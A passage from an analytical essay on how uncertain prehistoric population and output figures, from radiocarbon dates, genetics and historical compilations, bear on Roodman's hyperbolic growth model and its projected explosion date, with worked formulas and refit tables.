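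A steady rate so close to zero is also odd. Using survival rates from modern hunter-gatherers, Zahid and colleagues calculate that growth of 0.04% a year requires 4.11 births per woman, and that 4.15 would double that rate. Other researchers think that farming raised fertility by about two births per woman. If survival had not changed, the population would have grown by more than 1% a year and become thousands of times larger within a millennium, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births.

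The match between regions is weaker evidence than it looks. Zahid and colleagues also list a world growth rate of 0.043% a year from 12,000 to 2,000 years ago, which they calculated from an earlier version of HYDE. They call this method completely independent of theirs. HYDE's population figures do not come from radiocarbon dates, but they are largely guesses that radiocarbon dates ought to test.

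An average over ten thousand years can also hide large changes in the growth rate. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, population grew sixteen times as fast after 5000 BCE as before it, yet their average from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE is about 0.04% a year too.

The fit for Wyoming and Colorado also leaves out the last 6,000 years, because the curve levels off in that period and then declines. Zahid and colleagues attribute this to slower growth or emigration, since a curve for the whole continent shows no such decline. They may be right, but fitting an exponential only to the part of a curve that looks exponential is likely to produce a steady rate.

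World population also cannot have kept growing at 0.04% a year until the industrial era, if the historical estimates are anywhere near correct. Counting back at that rate from a billion people in 1800 gives almost 490 million in 1 CE, well above the highest estimate in the Census Bureau's table.

### When decay looks like growth

To correct for loss, Zahid and colleagues divide the summed curve by a formula for the share of datable material that survives:

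surviving material ∝ (t + 2,176)^(−1.39)

Here t is the number of years before 1950. The formula has the same shape as a hyperbolic growth curve. If a population's size stayed constant and its remains disappeared exactly as the formula describes, the number of surviving dates would rise along a hyperbola with a scale exponent of 0.72 and an explosion date of about 4126 CE. A fit to the uncorrected dates would therefore show accelerating growth even though the population was constant.

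For the period Zahid and colleagues studied, the correction is modest. It lowers the growth rate from 0.053% to 0.041%, though that is already four times their stated margin of error of 0.003 percentage points. It gets larger toward the present:

| Years before 1950 | Apparent growth per year from loss alone |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.011% |
| 3,000 | 0.027% |
| 1,000 | 0.044% |

For dates from a thousand years ago, the correction for loss is as large as the growth rate that Zahid and colleagues measured. Radiocarbon evidence about whether growth sped up in the last few millennia therefore depends heavily on the right formula for loss.

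### Booms and recessions

Even within Wyoming and Colorado, growth was steady only on average. The curve stayed within a factor of 1.25 of the fitted exponential about half the time, and over single centuries the population rose or fell at more than ten times its long-run rate.

Freeman, Robinson and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations*. People find ways to get more food from the land, typically by producing and eating more carbohydrates, and the population grows. Each innovation eventually stops increasing the food supply. Damage to resources shows up only after a delay, so the population may by then be too large for its land, and a deep recession can follow. Over thousands of years, repeated waves add up to roughly exponential growth. *A model of long-term population growth*, from some of the same researchers, describes such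 waves among foragers as well as farmers.

Setbacks may even help keep the long-run rate steady. According to the Max Planck Institute's *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations*, an analysis led by the archaeologist Philip Riris found that populations that suffered frequent downturns became better at withstanding and recovering from them.

Waves of growth and decline might also reconcile Zahid and colleagues' findings with research that points the other way. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared summed radiocarbon dates with the share of young people among the skeletons in prehistoric European cemeteries, which rises with the birth rate. Both measures show faster growth after farming arrived. Crema and Shoda (2021), in *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*, found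 that growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about a century after the earliest signs of rice farming. But many of Europe's early farming populations later shrank, by 30 to 60% in some estimates, and a boom followed by a bust can leave the average growth rate over several thousand years unchanged.

For most of prehistory, the population figures in a hyperbolic fit are a thousand years or more apart, so the long-run average growth rate affects the fit more than the boom does. The evidence on that average is also divided. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima and colleagues used a global database of radiocarbon dates to argue that population and innovation reinforced each other, as the hyperbolic theory requires.

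### What else moves the curve

In *Summed radiocarbon calibrations as a population proxy*, Contreras and Meadows (2014) tested the method under ideal conditions, assuming that datable remains were exactly proportional to population and that nothing had distorted the record since. They drew random samples from a known population curve, such as Europe's fall and recovery around the Black Death, gave them realistic measurement errors, calibrated them and added them up. They then checked whether the original rise or fall was still visible. Telling a real change from noise generally took far more samples than archaeologists have.

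They concede that the method may detect a simple pattern, such as rapid growth when farming first arrives. But archaeologists can already see that growth from the number and size of settlements.

Calibration adds false peaks to summed radiocarbon dates. Where the calibration curve is steep, many measurements convert to a narrow range of years, so the sum rises sharply even if the true dates are evenly spaced. Because the atmosphere mixes, this tends to happen at the same dates all over the world. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reports growth cycles on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, often in step with solar activity. Calibration could produce some of this pattern, because solar activity affects how much radioactive carbon forms in the atmosphere and therefore shapes the calibration curve.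 Settlement data, which do not have this problem, support the cycle in Europe.

Archaeologists also radiocarbon-date some periods much more than others. Around the Mediterranean they often use radiocarbon for early prehistory but almost never for Greek and Roman times, when coins and pottery give better dates, so a summed curve could make the Roman Empire look nearly empty. The centuries with ancient censuses are among those with the fewest radiocarbon dates, so the two kinds of evidence can't be linked where that would be most useful. In southern Asia, Lima and colleagues found many dates between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none before or after, which they attributed to researchers' choices about what to study.

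Soil and climate affect which remains survive long enough to date. Becerra-Valdivia, Leal-Cervantes and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in sample processing within radiocarbon dating*, list fourteen assumptions behind population curves, including that every sample will yield enough carbon to measure. At Oxford's radiocarbon laboratory, 11 to 21% of samples of common materials fail. In one project, about half the bones from cool northern Spain were good enough to process, but only 12% of those from the south were. Population curves can therefore underestimate how many people lived in warm regions.

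People's habits also affect the number of radiocarbon dates. Contreras and Meadows point out that where bone survives poorly, the curve might follow the popularity of cremation instead of the population. *p3k14c, a synthetic global database of archaeological radiocarbon dates*, which describes the database that Lima and colleagues used, notes that waste grows less than proportionally with population. If doubling the population raised waste by only 70%, true growth of 0.05% a year would show up as slightly less than 0.04%. A constant ratio between the two growth rates would not create or hide acceleration, but a change in how much each person burned or threw away could do either.

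On Easter Island, choices about the data were enough to reverse a finding about population. One team found a decline before Europeans arrived. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* rejects that finding and attributes it partly to how the samples were handled. The earlier analysis treated a single settlement as about 15 sites and included some 70 dates from ceremonial places that probably had little to do with population size.

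Independent evidence sometimes supports the population trends inferred from radiocarbon dates. In the American Southwest, archaeologists can date wooden beams to the year by counting tree rings. *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest* compares the tree-ring and radiocarbon records, and both rise until the late thirteenth century and then drop rapidly. The tree-ring record also shows swings of about 150 years that do not appear in the radiocarbon record.

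### What newer methods fix

Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A new approach to radiocarbon summarisation*, abandon the summed curve altogether, arguing that it is not a valid estimate of anything. The method calibrates each sample independently, although combining the samples assumes that they share a history. The resulting curve also fluctuates too much and has no sound margin of error. Researchers often calculate one by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result many times from random redraws of the data, but Heaton and colleagues show that this does not work for summed curves. They name the study by Zahid and colleagues among those that relied on bootstrapping.

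Their replacement treats each dated object as a random event and assumes that the rate of these events stays constant between jumps. A computer tries many histories with different numbers and timings of jumps, calibrating all the samples together, and keeps each history in proportion to how well it fits the measurements. The result includes a margin of error and the probable dates of any abrupt changes.

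Timpson and colleagues, in *Directly modelling population dynamics in the South American Arid Diagonal* (2021), instead describe population change as a few straight lines joined end to end, and add another line only if the data justify it. In tests on artificial data, this avoided false booms and busts when samples were few. They then applied it to the dry belt that runs across South America. With generations of 25 years, their results come to:

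| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Before about 10,800 years ago | 0.16% |
| 10,800 to 7,100 years ago | −0.002% |
| 7,100 to 2,500 years ago | 0.02% |

Growth was fastest at the start, when the population was smallest, as one would expect when people settle empty land. This pattern fits neither a constant growth rate of 0.04% nor a hyperbola.

The newer methods deal with calibration and with noise from small samples. They can't recover data from bones that dissolved or samples that nobody paid to date, and Heaton and colleagues warn that no automatic procedure will correct a biased sample. This bias is the larger problem for a hyperbolic fit, because false peaks that last a few centuries mostly average out over 7,000 years, but a gradual change in how much material survives or in what interests archaeologists does not.

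### What genetic diversity can show

Geneticists can use rare genetic variants to estimate when a population began to grow, without relying on archaeological finds. Mutations accumulate as people have children, and a larger population produces more mutations. When a population has grown, its members carry unusually many rare variants, because many lineages branched off recently and each has picked up its own mutations.

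Genetic studies estimate the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised breeding population that would show the observed genetic diversity. This can be very different from a head count. There are 8.3 billion humans, but Birchenall (2007) notes in *Population and Technology* that we are less genetically diverse than the other great apes.

Effective population size can be far below the average number of people, mainly because a crash destroys genetic diversity and later growth restores it only slowly. Over time, effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation, an average that depends mostly on the smallest values. A population of 1 million for nine generations out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth averages about 900,000 people, but its effective size is only about 9,900, the same as that of a population that always stayed at 9,900. Birchenall points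 out that researchers using the methods of the time could not tell whether humans descended from a population that was small for very long periods or from a larger one that repeatedly crashed.

Population growth is easier to detect than population size. In *Rapid, global demographic expansions after the origins of agriculture*, Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011) used mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, to separate lineages associated with farmers from those associated with hunter-gatherers. They found population expansions in Europe, Africa and Southeast Asia within the last 10,000 years. Growth after farming began was about five times as fast as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers.

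Other studies place the start of growth earlier. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2011), in *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time*, also used mitochondrial DNA and concluded that East Asia's main expansion began before farming. *An earlier revolution* lists several more studies with that result, but cautions that dating with mitochondrial DNA is difficult. The estimated age of an expansion is inversely proportional to the assumed mutation rate. If mutations occur 30% faster than a study assumes, an expansion it dates to 13,000 years ago actually happened 10,000 years ago. In some regions, that would move the expansion from before farming to after it.

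Both sets of findings may also be right. In *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, Hawks proposes that African populations grew once before 30,000 years ago and again after farming spread. In that case, growth could have begun long before farming and still sped up because of it.

The fivefold increase in growth rate that Gignoux and colleagues found is compatible with a hyperbola, but also with a new growth mode replacing an old one. In Hanson's model, the growth rate rises much more between hunting and farming, by a factor of more than a hundred. However, Gignoux and colleagues compared farmers with hunter-gatherers who were already expanding, while Hanson's hunting rate is an average across two million years of booms and crashes.

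### Genetic evidence for the earliest figures

Hanson regarded Deevey's population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE as forty-year-old speculation and replaced them with two others. The anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues had inferred the first, about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, from genetic evidence of a bottleneck, a time when the ancestral population was very small. The second was Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million, which Hanson assigned to 750,000 BCE.

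There was good reason to doubt Deevey's population figures, and he later described his own treatment as "not very professional". Birchenall observes that Deevey assumed a rising density as well as a growing inhabited area, which makes growth accelerate by construction. Modern hunter-gatherers live at lower densities in temperate regions than in the tropics, so the spread out of Africa may well have lowered the average density.

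The replacement estimates also have problems. An effective population size of 10,000 covers only the ancestors of people alive today and leaves out groups that died out. Weiss's estimate of half a million is doubtful because the paper probably contains an error, which Roodman noticed. The paper's own area and density figures imply 9.65 million people.

The choice affects which growth model the data seem to support. These are the growth rates up to 10,000 BCE, when every version reaches McEvedy and Jones's 4 million:

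| Early figures | Growth per year in successive intervals |
|---|---|
| Deevey | 0.00030%, 0.00044%, 0.0012% |
| Hanson | 0.00031%, 0.00028% |
| Hanson, with 9.65 million for Weiss | 0.00055%, −0.00012% |

Deevey's figures accelerate, as hyperbolic growth would, while Hanson's grow at a nearly constant rate, as his model assumes for the hunting era. If Weiss's paper should have given the larger number, the population grew and then shrank by more than half, which neither model describes. Hawks and colleagues had concluded only that the evidence could not rule out exponential growth, so the data for this period are too sparse to choose between the two models. Roodman's preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE, so the dispute does not affect it.

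### Regional growth rates and world totals

Radiocarbon dates and DNA cannot replace the guessed world totals. Converting a summed curve of radiocarbon dates into a number of people requires a population estimate for at least one point in time. Crema and Bevan note that the heights of curves from different datasets are not comparable, so researchers cannot simply add the regional curves together. A curve that pooled all the world's dates would mostly follow research budgets. Europe, which has over 91,000 dates, would count for far more than its share of people. Weighting each region by its population would fix that, but the weights would have to come from sources like McEvedy and Jones.

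Radiocarbon dates are better suited to testing how fast a single region grew over several thousand years. The results limit what a compiler can plausibly assume about that region, but they don't apply directly to the whole world, and Garfinkel and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have drawn different lessons from them about hyperbolic growth. If two regions start with a million people each, and one grows by 0.02% a year and the other by 0.06%, their combined population grows by 0.04% a year at first. After 5,000 years, the faster-growing region has most of the people and the combined rate is 0.055%, although neither region's growth rate has changed. The world's growth rate can therefore rise somewhat even if every region grows at a constant rate and larger populations don't speed up growth.

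## How an error in an early figure changes the projected explosion date

In a hyperbolic model without random shocks, the time left until the explosion date depends only on the scale exponent B and on how fast the curve is growing today. Figures for ancient times affect the date only by helping to determine the shape of the curve. The worked examples below are illustrations calculated from published figures, not new fits to the full data.

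### The date formula

A curve whose size today is y₀ reaches infinity after y₀^(−B)/(sB) years. Today's growth rate on the curve, g, equals s × y₀^B, so y₀^(−B) can be replaced by s/g. The s then cancels, which leaves

years to explosion = 1 / (B × g)

If B is 0.5 and the curve is growing by 2% a year, it has 100 years left. Doubling either number halves the wait.

In Roodman's preferred fit, B is 0.552 and s is 0.000147, with output in billions of dollars. World output in 2019 was $73,640 billion, so

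g = 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 = 0.071, or 7.1% a year

years to explosion = 1 / (0.552 × 0.071) = about 25

That puts the explosion in about 2044. Roodman reports a median of 2047, and the random shocks in the full model account for nearly all of the difference.

The formula works about as well for two of Roodman's other fits:

| Fit | B | Growth on the curve in 2019 | Actual growth in 2019 | Date from the formula | Roodman's median |
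|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, one figure per decade since 1950 | 0.552 | 7.1% | 2.9% | 2044 | 2047 |
| Output, one figure per year since 1950 | 0.429 | 4.4% | 2.9% | 2071 | 2073 |
| Population, one figure per decade since 1950 | 0.558 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 2165 | 2175 |

The population fit has almost the same B as the preferred output fit, but its projected explosion date is more than a century later because population on the curve grows only a sixth as fast as output. The two output fits use the same figures for every year before 1950, so the 26-year gap between their median dates comes entirely from how recent data are treated.

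### Growth on the curve and actual growth

World output grew by about 2.9% in 2019, well under half the rate on Roodman's preferred curve. Putting 2.9% into the formula with the same B gives an explosion after 62 years, in about 2081. The date moves by 37 years even though B and the ancient figures stay the same.

The gap exists because the curve does not have to match the latest growth rate. The fitting method chooses the values of B and s that make all 35 observations most likely, and it treats any departure from the curve as a random shock. Roodman found that output since 1960 has fallen further and further short of the model's predictions. In the model, however, the shock from a slow decade does not carry over, and the next decade's expected growth depends only on the size of the economy. At its 2019 size, expected growth returns immediately to about 7%. Roodman's test casts doubt on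 this because it shows that the model's errors tend to persist from one observation to the next.

The later date isn't necessarily a better forecast, because it requires growth to start at 2.9% and then speed up along a hyperbola, and growth has not sped up that way in recent decades. But the comparison shows that the 2047 date depends heavily on treating the recent slowdown as chance.

Early figures can also affect the growth rate that the fitted curve gives for today. On a graph of growth rate against size, with both on logarithmic scales, the growth equation is a straight line with slope B. If ancient growth was slower than the estimates suggest, correcting them lowers the left end of the line, which makes the line steeper and raises its right end. The projected explosion date then moves closer, both because B is higher and because the fitted growth rate for today is higher.

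Suppose the line pivots around the world economy of 1820, when growth on Roodman's curve is about 0.56% a year. Lowering B to 0.50 puts growth in 2019 at 5.6% and the explosion in 2054. Raising B to 0.60 gives 8.9% and 2037. Changing B by about 0.05 thus moves the date by seven to ten years, close to the standard error of eight years that Roodman reports.

### Errors that leave the date alone

Multiplying every figure in the series by the same number does not change the explosion date. The growth rates and B stay the same, and only s changes to account for the new units. For example, Maddison's $400 subsistence income in 1990 dollars is about $658 in 2011 dollars. If every output figure rose by that factor of 1.645, s would fall by 24% and the curve would still reach infinity in the same year. This is also true of Roodman's model with random shocks.

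Some errors change B without changing the date. Raising a hyperbola to a power gives another hyperbola with the same explosion date. If output always grew 1.04 times as fast as population, as it does before 1 CE in Roodman's series, B would be about 4% lower in a fit to output than in a fit to population. But the growth rate g would be 4% higher, so B × g, and therefore the date, would be the same.

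The real errors are large for ancient times and almost zero for recent decades, unlike either of these forms. They therefore change the contrast between ancient and modern growth that determines B.

The rough estimate of B from just two periods, 5000 to 4000 BCE and 2010 to 2019, is enough to show the effect. The table reworks it with different early figures and adds the explosion date if output was growing by 3.5% in 2019:

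| Change to the early figures | Growth per year, 5000 to 4000 BCE | B | Explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035% | 0.45 | 2082 |
| Both figures doubled | 0.035% | 0.48 | 2077 |
| Both figures halved | 0.035% | 0.42 | 2086 |
| 5000 BCE lowered by 30% | 0.071% | 0.37 | 2096 |
| 5000 BCE raised by 20% | 0.017% | 0.53 | 2072 |

Doubling both early figures moves the projected date by only about five years. The modern economy is some 27,000 times as large as the ancient one, and B changes little if the true ratio is 13,000 or 54,000. An error of 20 or 30% in just one of the early figures moves the date more, because it halves or doubles the ancient growth rate.

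Larger errors can make the calculation impossible. Replacing the atlas's 5 million people in 5000 BCE with HYDE's 19 million, while keeping the atlas's 7 million for 4000 BCE, would imply that population fell by almost two thirds in a thousand years. The growth rate would then be negative, so it could not give a positive B. A fit to the whole series is less sensitive to such an error because it uses many other intervals.

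### How many people in 1 CE would remove the acceleration?

The estimate for 1 CE is particularly important because it separates the first ten thousand years of farming from the fifteen centuries before the modern era. Roodman's population series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037% a year before 1 CE to 0.064% a year after it.

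For growth to be the same in both periods, the population in 1 CE would have to be

4 × (438/4)^(10,000/11,499) = about 237 million

This is 41% above Roodman's figure. With anything higher, growth slows after 1 CE. Christiano made much the same point in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, observing that the apparent speed-up is sensitive to a 1.5-fold error in the population of 1 CE. Multiplying Roodman's figure by 1.5 gives 252 million people, and growth then falls slightly, from 0.041% to 0.037% a year.

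Several published estimates are near or above the break-even point. The next table puts them into the calculation one at a time, with the figures for 10,000 BCE and 1500 unchanged. The last two columns describe the hyperbola that passes exactly through the three points:

| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Growth per year before 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 | B | Explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
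| 168 (Roodman) | 0.037% | 0.064% | 0.22 | about 8000 CE |
| 200 (Thomlinson) | 0.039% | 0.052% | 0.12 | about 17,000 CE |
| 230 (roughly Maddison's own total) | 0.041% | 0.043% | 0.02 | about 94,000 CE |
| 237 (break-even) | 0.041% | 0.041% | 0 | never |
| 255 (Biraben) | 0.042% | 0.036% | below 0 | never |
| 300 (United Nations, 1999) | 0.043% | 0.025% | below 0 | never |

HYDE's estimate of 232 million would leave growth almost constant, while any figure in Durand's range of 270 to 330 million implies a slowdown. Biraben and the UN also give higher populations for 1500 than Roodman does, at 460 and 500 million. Using those figures for 1500 makes the slowdown smaller but does not remove it.

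The break-even point depends on the other two guesses, and the figure for 1500 matters more because 1 CE is much closer in time to 1500 than to 10,000 BCE. Thomlinson's tenfold range for 10,000 BCE, from 1 million to 10 million, only moves the break-even point from 198 million to 268 million. Raising the figure for 1500 from 438 million to 500 million moves it to 266 million.

Even with Roodman's figure for 1 CE, the curve through the three early points puts the explosion about 6,000 years from now. Population on that curve grows by only 0.07% a year in 1500, and with a B of 0.22 the formula puts the explosion about 6,500 years after that. The early figures can support the claim that growth was accelerating, but only modern growth rates bring the projected explosion into this century or the next.

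A regression on more of the early data is similarly uncertain. Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population up to 1700 and got a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. Any value above 0 is enough for an explosion, as Roodman pointed out in reply, but Garfinkel's range includes 0.

Changing the figure for 1 CE has a different effect on a fit to the complete series, which also has 150 million people in 200 BCE and 190 million in 200 CE. If only the figure for 1 CE were raised, to 237 million, the series would show growth of 0.23% a year over the two centuries before that date and a decline of 0.11% a year over the two centuries after it. A model with random shocks could fit this as a temporary rise and fall, with nearly the same B. Removing the acceleration from the full series would require raising the neighbouring figures as well. If the atlas's figure for 1 CE is too low, those figures are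 likely too low as well, because its compilers would probably have made the same mistake in them.

### Does joining two sources add growth?

Roodman uses the atlas for population up to 1400 and Maddison from 1500 onward. If Maddison's figures are generally higher than the atlas's, part of the apparent growth between 1400 and 1500 comes from the change of source.

Kremer's table uses the atlas's figures on both sides of the join, with 170 million people in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. In that table, population grows by 0.061% a year between those dates, compared with 0.064% in Roodman's series, so the join adds little to the growth rate over fifteen centuries. The join adds more between 1400 and 1500, the century in which it occurs, when population grows by 0.22% a year in Roodman's series and 0.19% in the atlas.

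Maddison's own figures are less reassuring. He put the world total for 1 CE at about 230 million, over a third higher than the atlas did. His figures for 1 CE and 1500 give growth of only 0.043% a year, barely more than the rate before 1 CE. Roodman takes the low early figure from the atlas and the later one from Maddison, which makes growth about one and a half times as fast as it is in Maddison. Maddison's total isn't independent evidence that the atlas is wrong, since according to Newberry he used the atlas to "fill holes" in his data. But using his figure for 1500 and not his figure for 1 CE still requires a justification.

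Kremer took more care with an earlier join, at 10,000 BCE, where his series switches from Deevey to the atlas. He recognised that a constant difference between the two sources would distort the growth rate, so he used the 0.0031% a year from Deevey's own series instead of the 0.0012% that the totals imply. Roodman's method models each total given the one before it, so it treats any difference between sources as growth.

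### How random error biases B

Each example so far has changed one or two figures in a known direction. Random errors in many figures, some too high and some too low, tend to make B too small rather than cancel out.

Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives

log(growth rate) = log(s) + B × log(size)

A simple regression estimates B as the slope of this line. Random errors in size spread the points out sideways. Some economies look larger than they were and others smaller, with no matching change in growth, so the slope comes out flatter. If the errors are classical, the result is approximately

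estimated B = true B × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true log sizes and E is the variance of the errors in them.

Errors in the size estimates bias B less when the data cover a wider range of sizes. In Roodman's output series from 10,000 BCE to 1400, log size has a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the true sizes vary that much and the typical error is about 35%, the estimated B is only 4% too low. From 1 to 1400 CE the standard deviation is only 0.33, and the same error makes the estimated B 45% too low. This bias therefore has little effect on a fit that runs from the Stone Age to the present, but it could easily hide acceleration in a test that covers only a few pre-industrial centuries.

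Each figure also affects the estimated growth rate for the period after it, which makes the bias worse. Suppose the figure for 1 CE is 10% too high and the one for 200 CE is right. The world then looks too large in 1 CE, and its growth over the next two centuries looks too slow by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Growth over that period in Roodman's population series is only 0.06% a year, so the error is almost as large as the growth. Spread over 5,000 years, the same 10% error would change the estimated annual growth rate by only 0.002 percentage points.

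Both effects flatten the line. They reduce B and tend to lower the growth rate at the modern end, so purely random errors in early figures would make the projected explosion date too late and can't explain an early date.

Roodman's method is more sophisticated than a regression in logarithms. It performed well on thousands of simulated histories, with almost no bias in B, but the simulated figures contained no measurement error. The standard errors of 0.05 for B and eight years for the date reflect how much chance in history could have affected the fit, with no separate allowance for compilers' mistakes.

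Roodman gives doubtful figures less weight, based on HYDE's margins of error, so the oldest figures count about a third as much as the newest. The reasoning behind the weights assumes that errors at successive dates are independent. Lower weights reduce how much a bad figure skews the fit but do not change the direction in which it skews it.

### Why the standard correction fails

If the errors were classical, a researcher could undo the bias by dividing the estimated B by V / (V + E). This requires knowing the size of the errors, which researchers usually estimate by comparing two independent measurements of the same thing.

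The population series lack independent measurements. Kremer has 170 million people in 1 CE and Roodman has 168 million, but they agree because both figures come from the atlas. Other published estimates for the same date go up to 400 million. Treating the two figures as independent would suggest an error of about 1%, and the correction would change almost nothing, but comparing them can't reveal an error they share.

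The compilers also copied within the atlas by modelling some countries on others, such as Afghanistan on Iran. Guinnane calls the copies "soft clones". Each one repeats any error in the original and adds another wherever the two countries differed.

Copied growth rates distort B in another way. In the atlas, population roughly doubles in each millennium from 4000 to 1000 BCE, so the growth rate stays between 0.06% and 0.07% a year while population rises sevenfold. This implies a B close to 0. The points lie close to a line because they all come from one assumption, so a correction for random scatter would change B very little.

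Rounding errors also break the classical rule, because they grow with population. Rounding can also make slow growth look like no growth. The atlas gives 190 million people for both 200 and 400 CE, so the growth rate between them is zero, which has no logarithm. A regression in logarithms would have to leave out that interval and every interval in which population fell. Leaving out only the periods without growth would make early growth look faster than it was, and so make B too low.

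Guinnane adds that even the direction of the bias is uncertain when errors are not classical. Every growth rate involves dividing by population, and if that population is badly measured, the division can bias a result that would otherwise be sound. He cites work by the economists Dean Hyslop and Guido Imbens that includes a case in which measurement error makes an estimated effect too large instead of too small. The atlas's figure for 1 CE could also lead to an overestimate, because its compilers chose a low figure partly to suit a rising curve, and a low figure for that date raises B.

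## Projected dates after early data are dropped, revised or reweighted

Hand calculations can show whether an error in an early figure makes the explosion date earlier or later, but finding out by how much requires refitting the whole series. Roodman ran eleven fits with different data, and their median explosion dates range from 2022 to 2175. The largest differences come from the treatment of recent data and the choice between output and population. Most changes to ancient figures moved the date by less than ten years.

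Roodman dated the technical paper June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. The data end in 2019, so the fits don't include the pandemic or the years since.

### Growth with shocks that compound

Roodman's model adds two terms to the growth equation:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ allows for steady decay, for instance when people forget useful knowledge. In Roodman's preferred fit, it subtracts only about 0.003% a year, too little to distinguish from zero. The random shocks are independent of one another, but their effects last. A century of favorable shocks leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster. When Roodman simulated twenty histories starting from the output of 10,000 BCE, one went to infinity by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE.

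Roodman fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded history most probable. A computer starts with trial values for s, B, δ and the size of the shocks. Given output in 10,000 BCE, these values imply a range of outputs for 5000 BCE, and the computer calculates how probable the recorded figure is. It repeats this from 5000 to 4000 BCE and for each later interval up to 2019, then combines the 35 results. It adjusts the trial values until the combined probability is as high as possible.

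The method works well even though the figures are very unevenly spaced in time. Kremer used least squares on average growth rates, which doesn't account for how a shock early in an interval compounds over the rest of it. Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories with a known B, and the least-squares estimates of B scattered almost three times as widely.

Roodman also assumed that shocks to the growth rate increase with the size of the economy, in proportion to y^(B/2). This assumption allows an exact formula for the probabilities, but Roodman acknowledges that it may misstate how random history was. In the preferred fit, a typical shock is about half a percentage point a year for the economy of 10,000 BCE and 10 points a year for that of 2019. With expected growth of 7%, 10-point shocks would make world output shrink in about one year out of four. In Roodman's data, it shrank only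 once between 1950 and 2019, by 0.7% in 2009.

The preferred fit uses one figure per decade, so annual ups and downs don't enter it directly. But because the model allows for large shocks, several decades of slow growth are only weak evidence against it. This helps explain how the fitted curve can show the economy growing at 7% a year when actual growth was 3%.

### How much the old figures count

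Roodman gives each observation a weight based on HYDE's margin of error for its date:

weight = 1 / (1 + 2h²)

Here h is the margin as a fraction, so a margin of 75% makes h equal to 0.75. The 2 is there because every observation compares two figures, each with its own error. The weights come to:

| Date | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE and earlier | ±100% | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 |
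| 1000 | ±46% | 0.71 |
| 1500 | ±31% | 0.84 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 1.00 |
| 2000 and later | ±1% | 1.00 |

The preferred fit gives modern data more weight than ancient data even before anyone drops or changes an early figure. Its seven observations from before the Common Era carry about 12% of the total weight, while the twelve from 1820 onward carry about 46%. The old observations probably affect B more than their weight suggests, because they are the only ones from a time when the economy was tiny.

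### The eleven fits

| Data | B | Median explosion date | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from 1 million BCE, yearly since 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, every ten years since 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| Output from 10,000 BCE, yearly since 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| Output from 10,000 BCE, every ten years since 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| Preferred series, early output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 | – |
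| Preferred series, early output raised | 0.62 | 2043 | – |
| Preferred series, stopped at 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 | – |
| De Long's output series from 10,000 BCE, stopped at 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 | – |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 |
| French output per person | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 |

The last three fits also start in 10,000 BCE and use one figure per decade since 1950.

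Dropping the three figures from before 10,000 BCE delays the explosion date by six years if the series has one figure per decade since 1950, and by 13 years if it has one per year. Switching from yearly to ten-yearly figures since 1950, the period with the best data, has a larger effect. It makes the date 19 years earlier in the series that starts in 1 million BCE and 26 years earlier in the series that starts in 10,000 BCE.

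Roodman thinned the recent figures because yearly data contain booms and slumps. A boom lifts the economy above its trend, and slower growth usually follows as the economy returns to that trend. In a model where only size affects growth, this looks like evidence that larger economies grow more slowly. Such booms and slumps appear only in the modern part of the series, where the economy is large, so they push B down. With yearly figures, 70 of the 97 observations date from 1950 or later, so the effect could be considerable.

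The argument for using ten-yearly data from 10,000 BCE is sensible, but Roodman describes the preference for it as mild. Someone could reasonably prefer yearly data, which would change the projected date from 2047 to 2073.

Leaving out just the last two figures, for 2010 and 2019, brings the date forward by 16 years. Seven of those years come from the change in starting point. On the preferred curve, an economy the size of the world's in 2000 would reach infinity in about 37 years, in 2037. The economy then grew more slowly than the curve, and from its actual size in 2019 it would take about another 25 years, until 2044. The rest of the difference comes from refitting the curve, since two decades of slow growth lower B from 0.60 to 0.55.

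The oldest figures matter much more for what the model implies about the past. The fit from 1 million BCE with yearly recent data gives a 98% chance that an economy starting at the earliest figure, $50 million a year, would never take off. That figure is Deevey's 125,000 people at $400 each. In this fit, decay exceeds growth whenever world output is below $77 million a year, so most simulated histories shrink toward zero. Dropping the three oldest figures cuts the chance of never taking off to 15%. With ten-yearly recent data, the same change cuts it from 61% to less than one in a billion.

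The explosion date hardly changes when the early data change because Roodman calculates it from output in 2019, by which time the economy is far past the danger of decay in every version of the model. The date is precise mostly because the projection starts so close to the projected explosion. From 2019, the preferred fit gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a standard error of eight years. From 10,000 BCE, it gives 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

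### Moving all the early figures together

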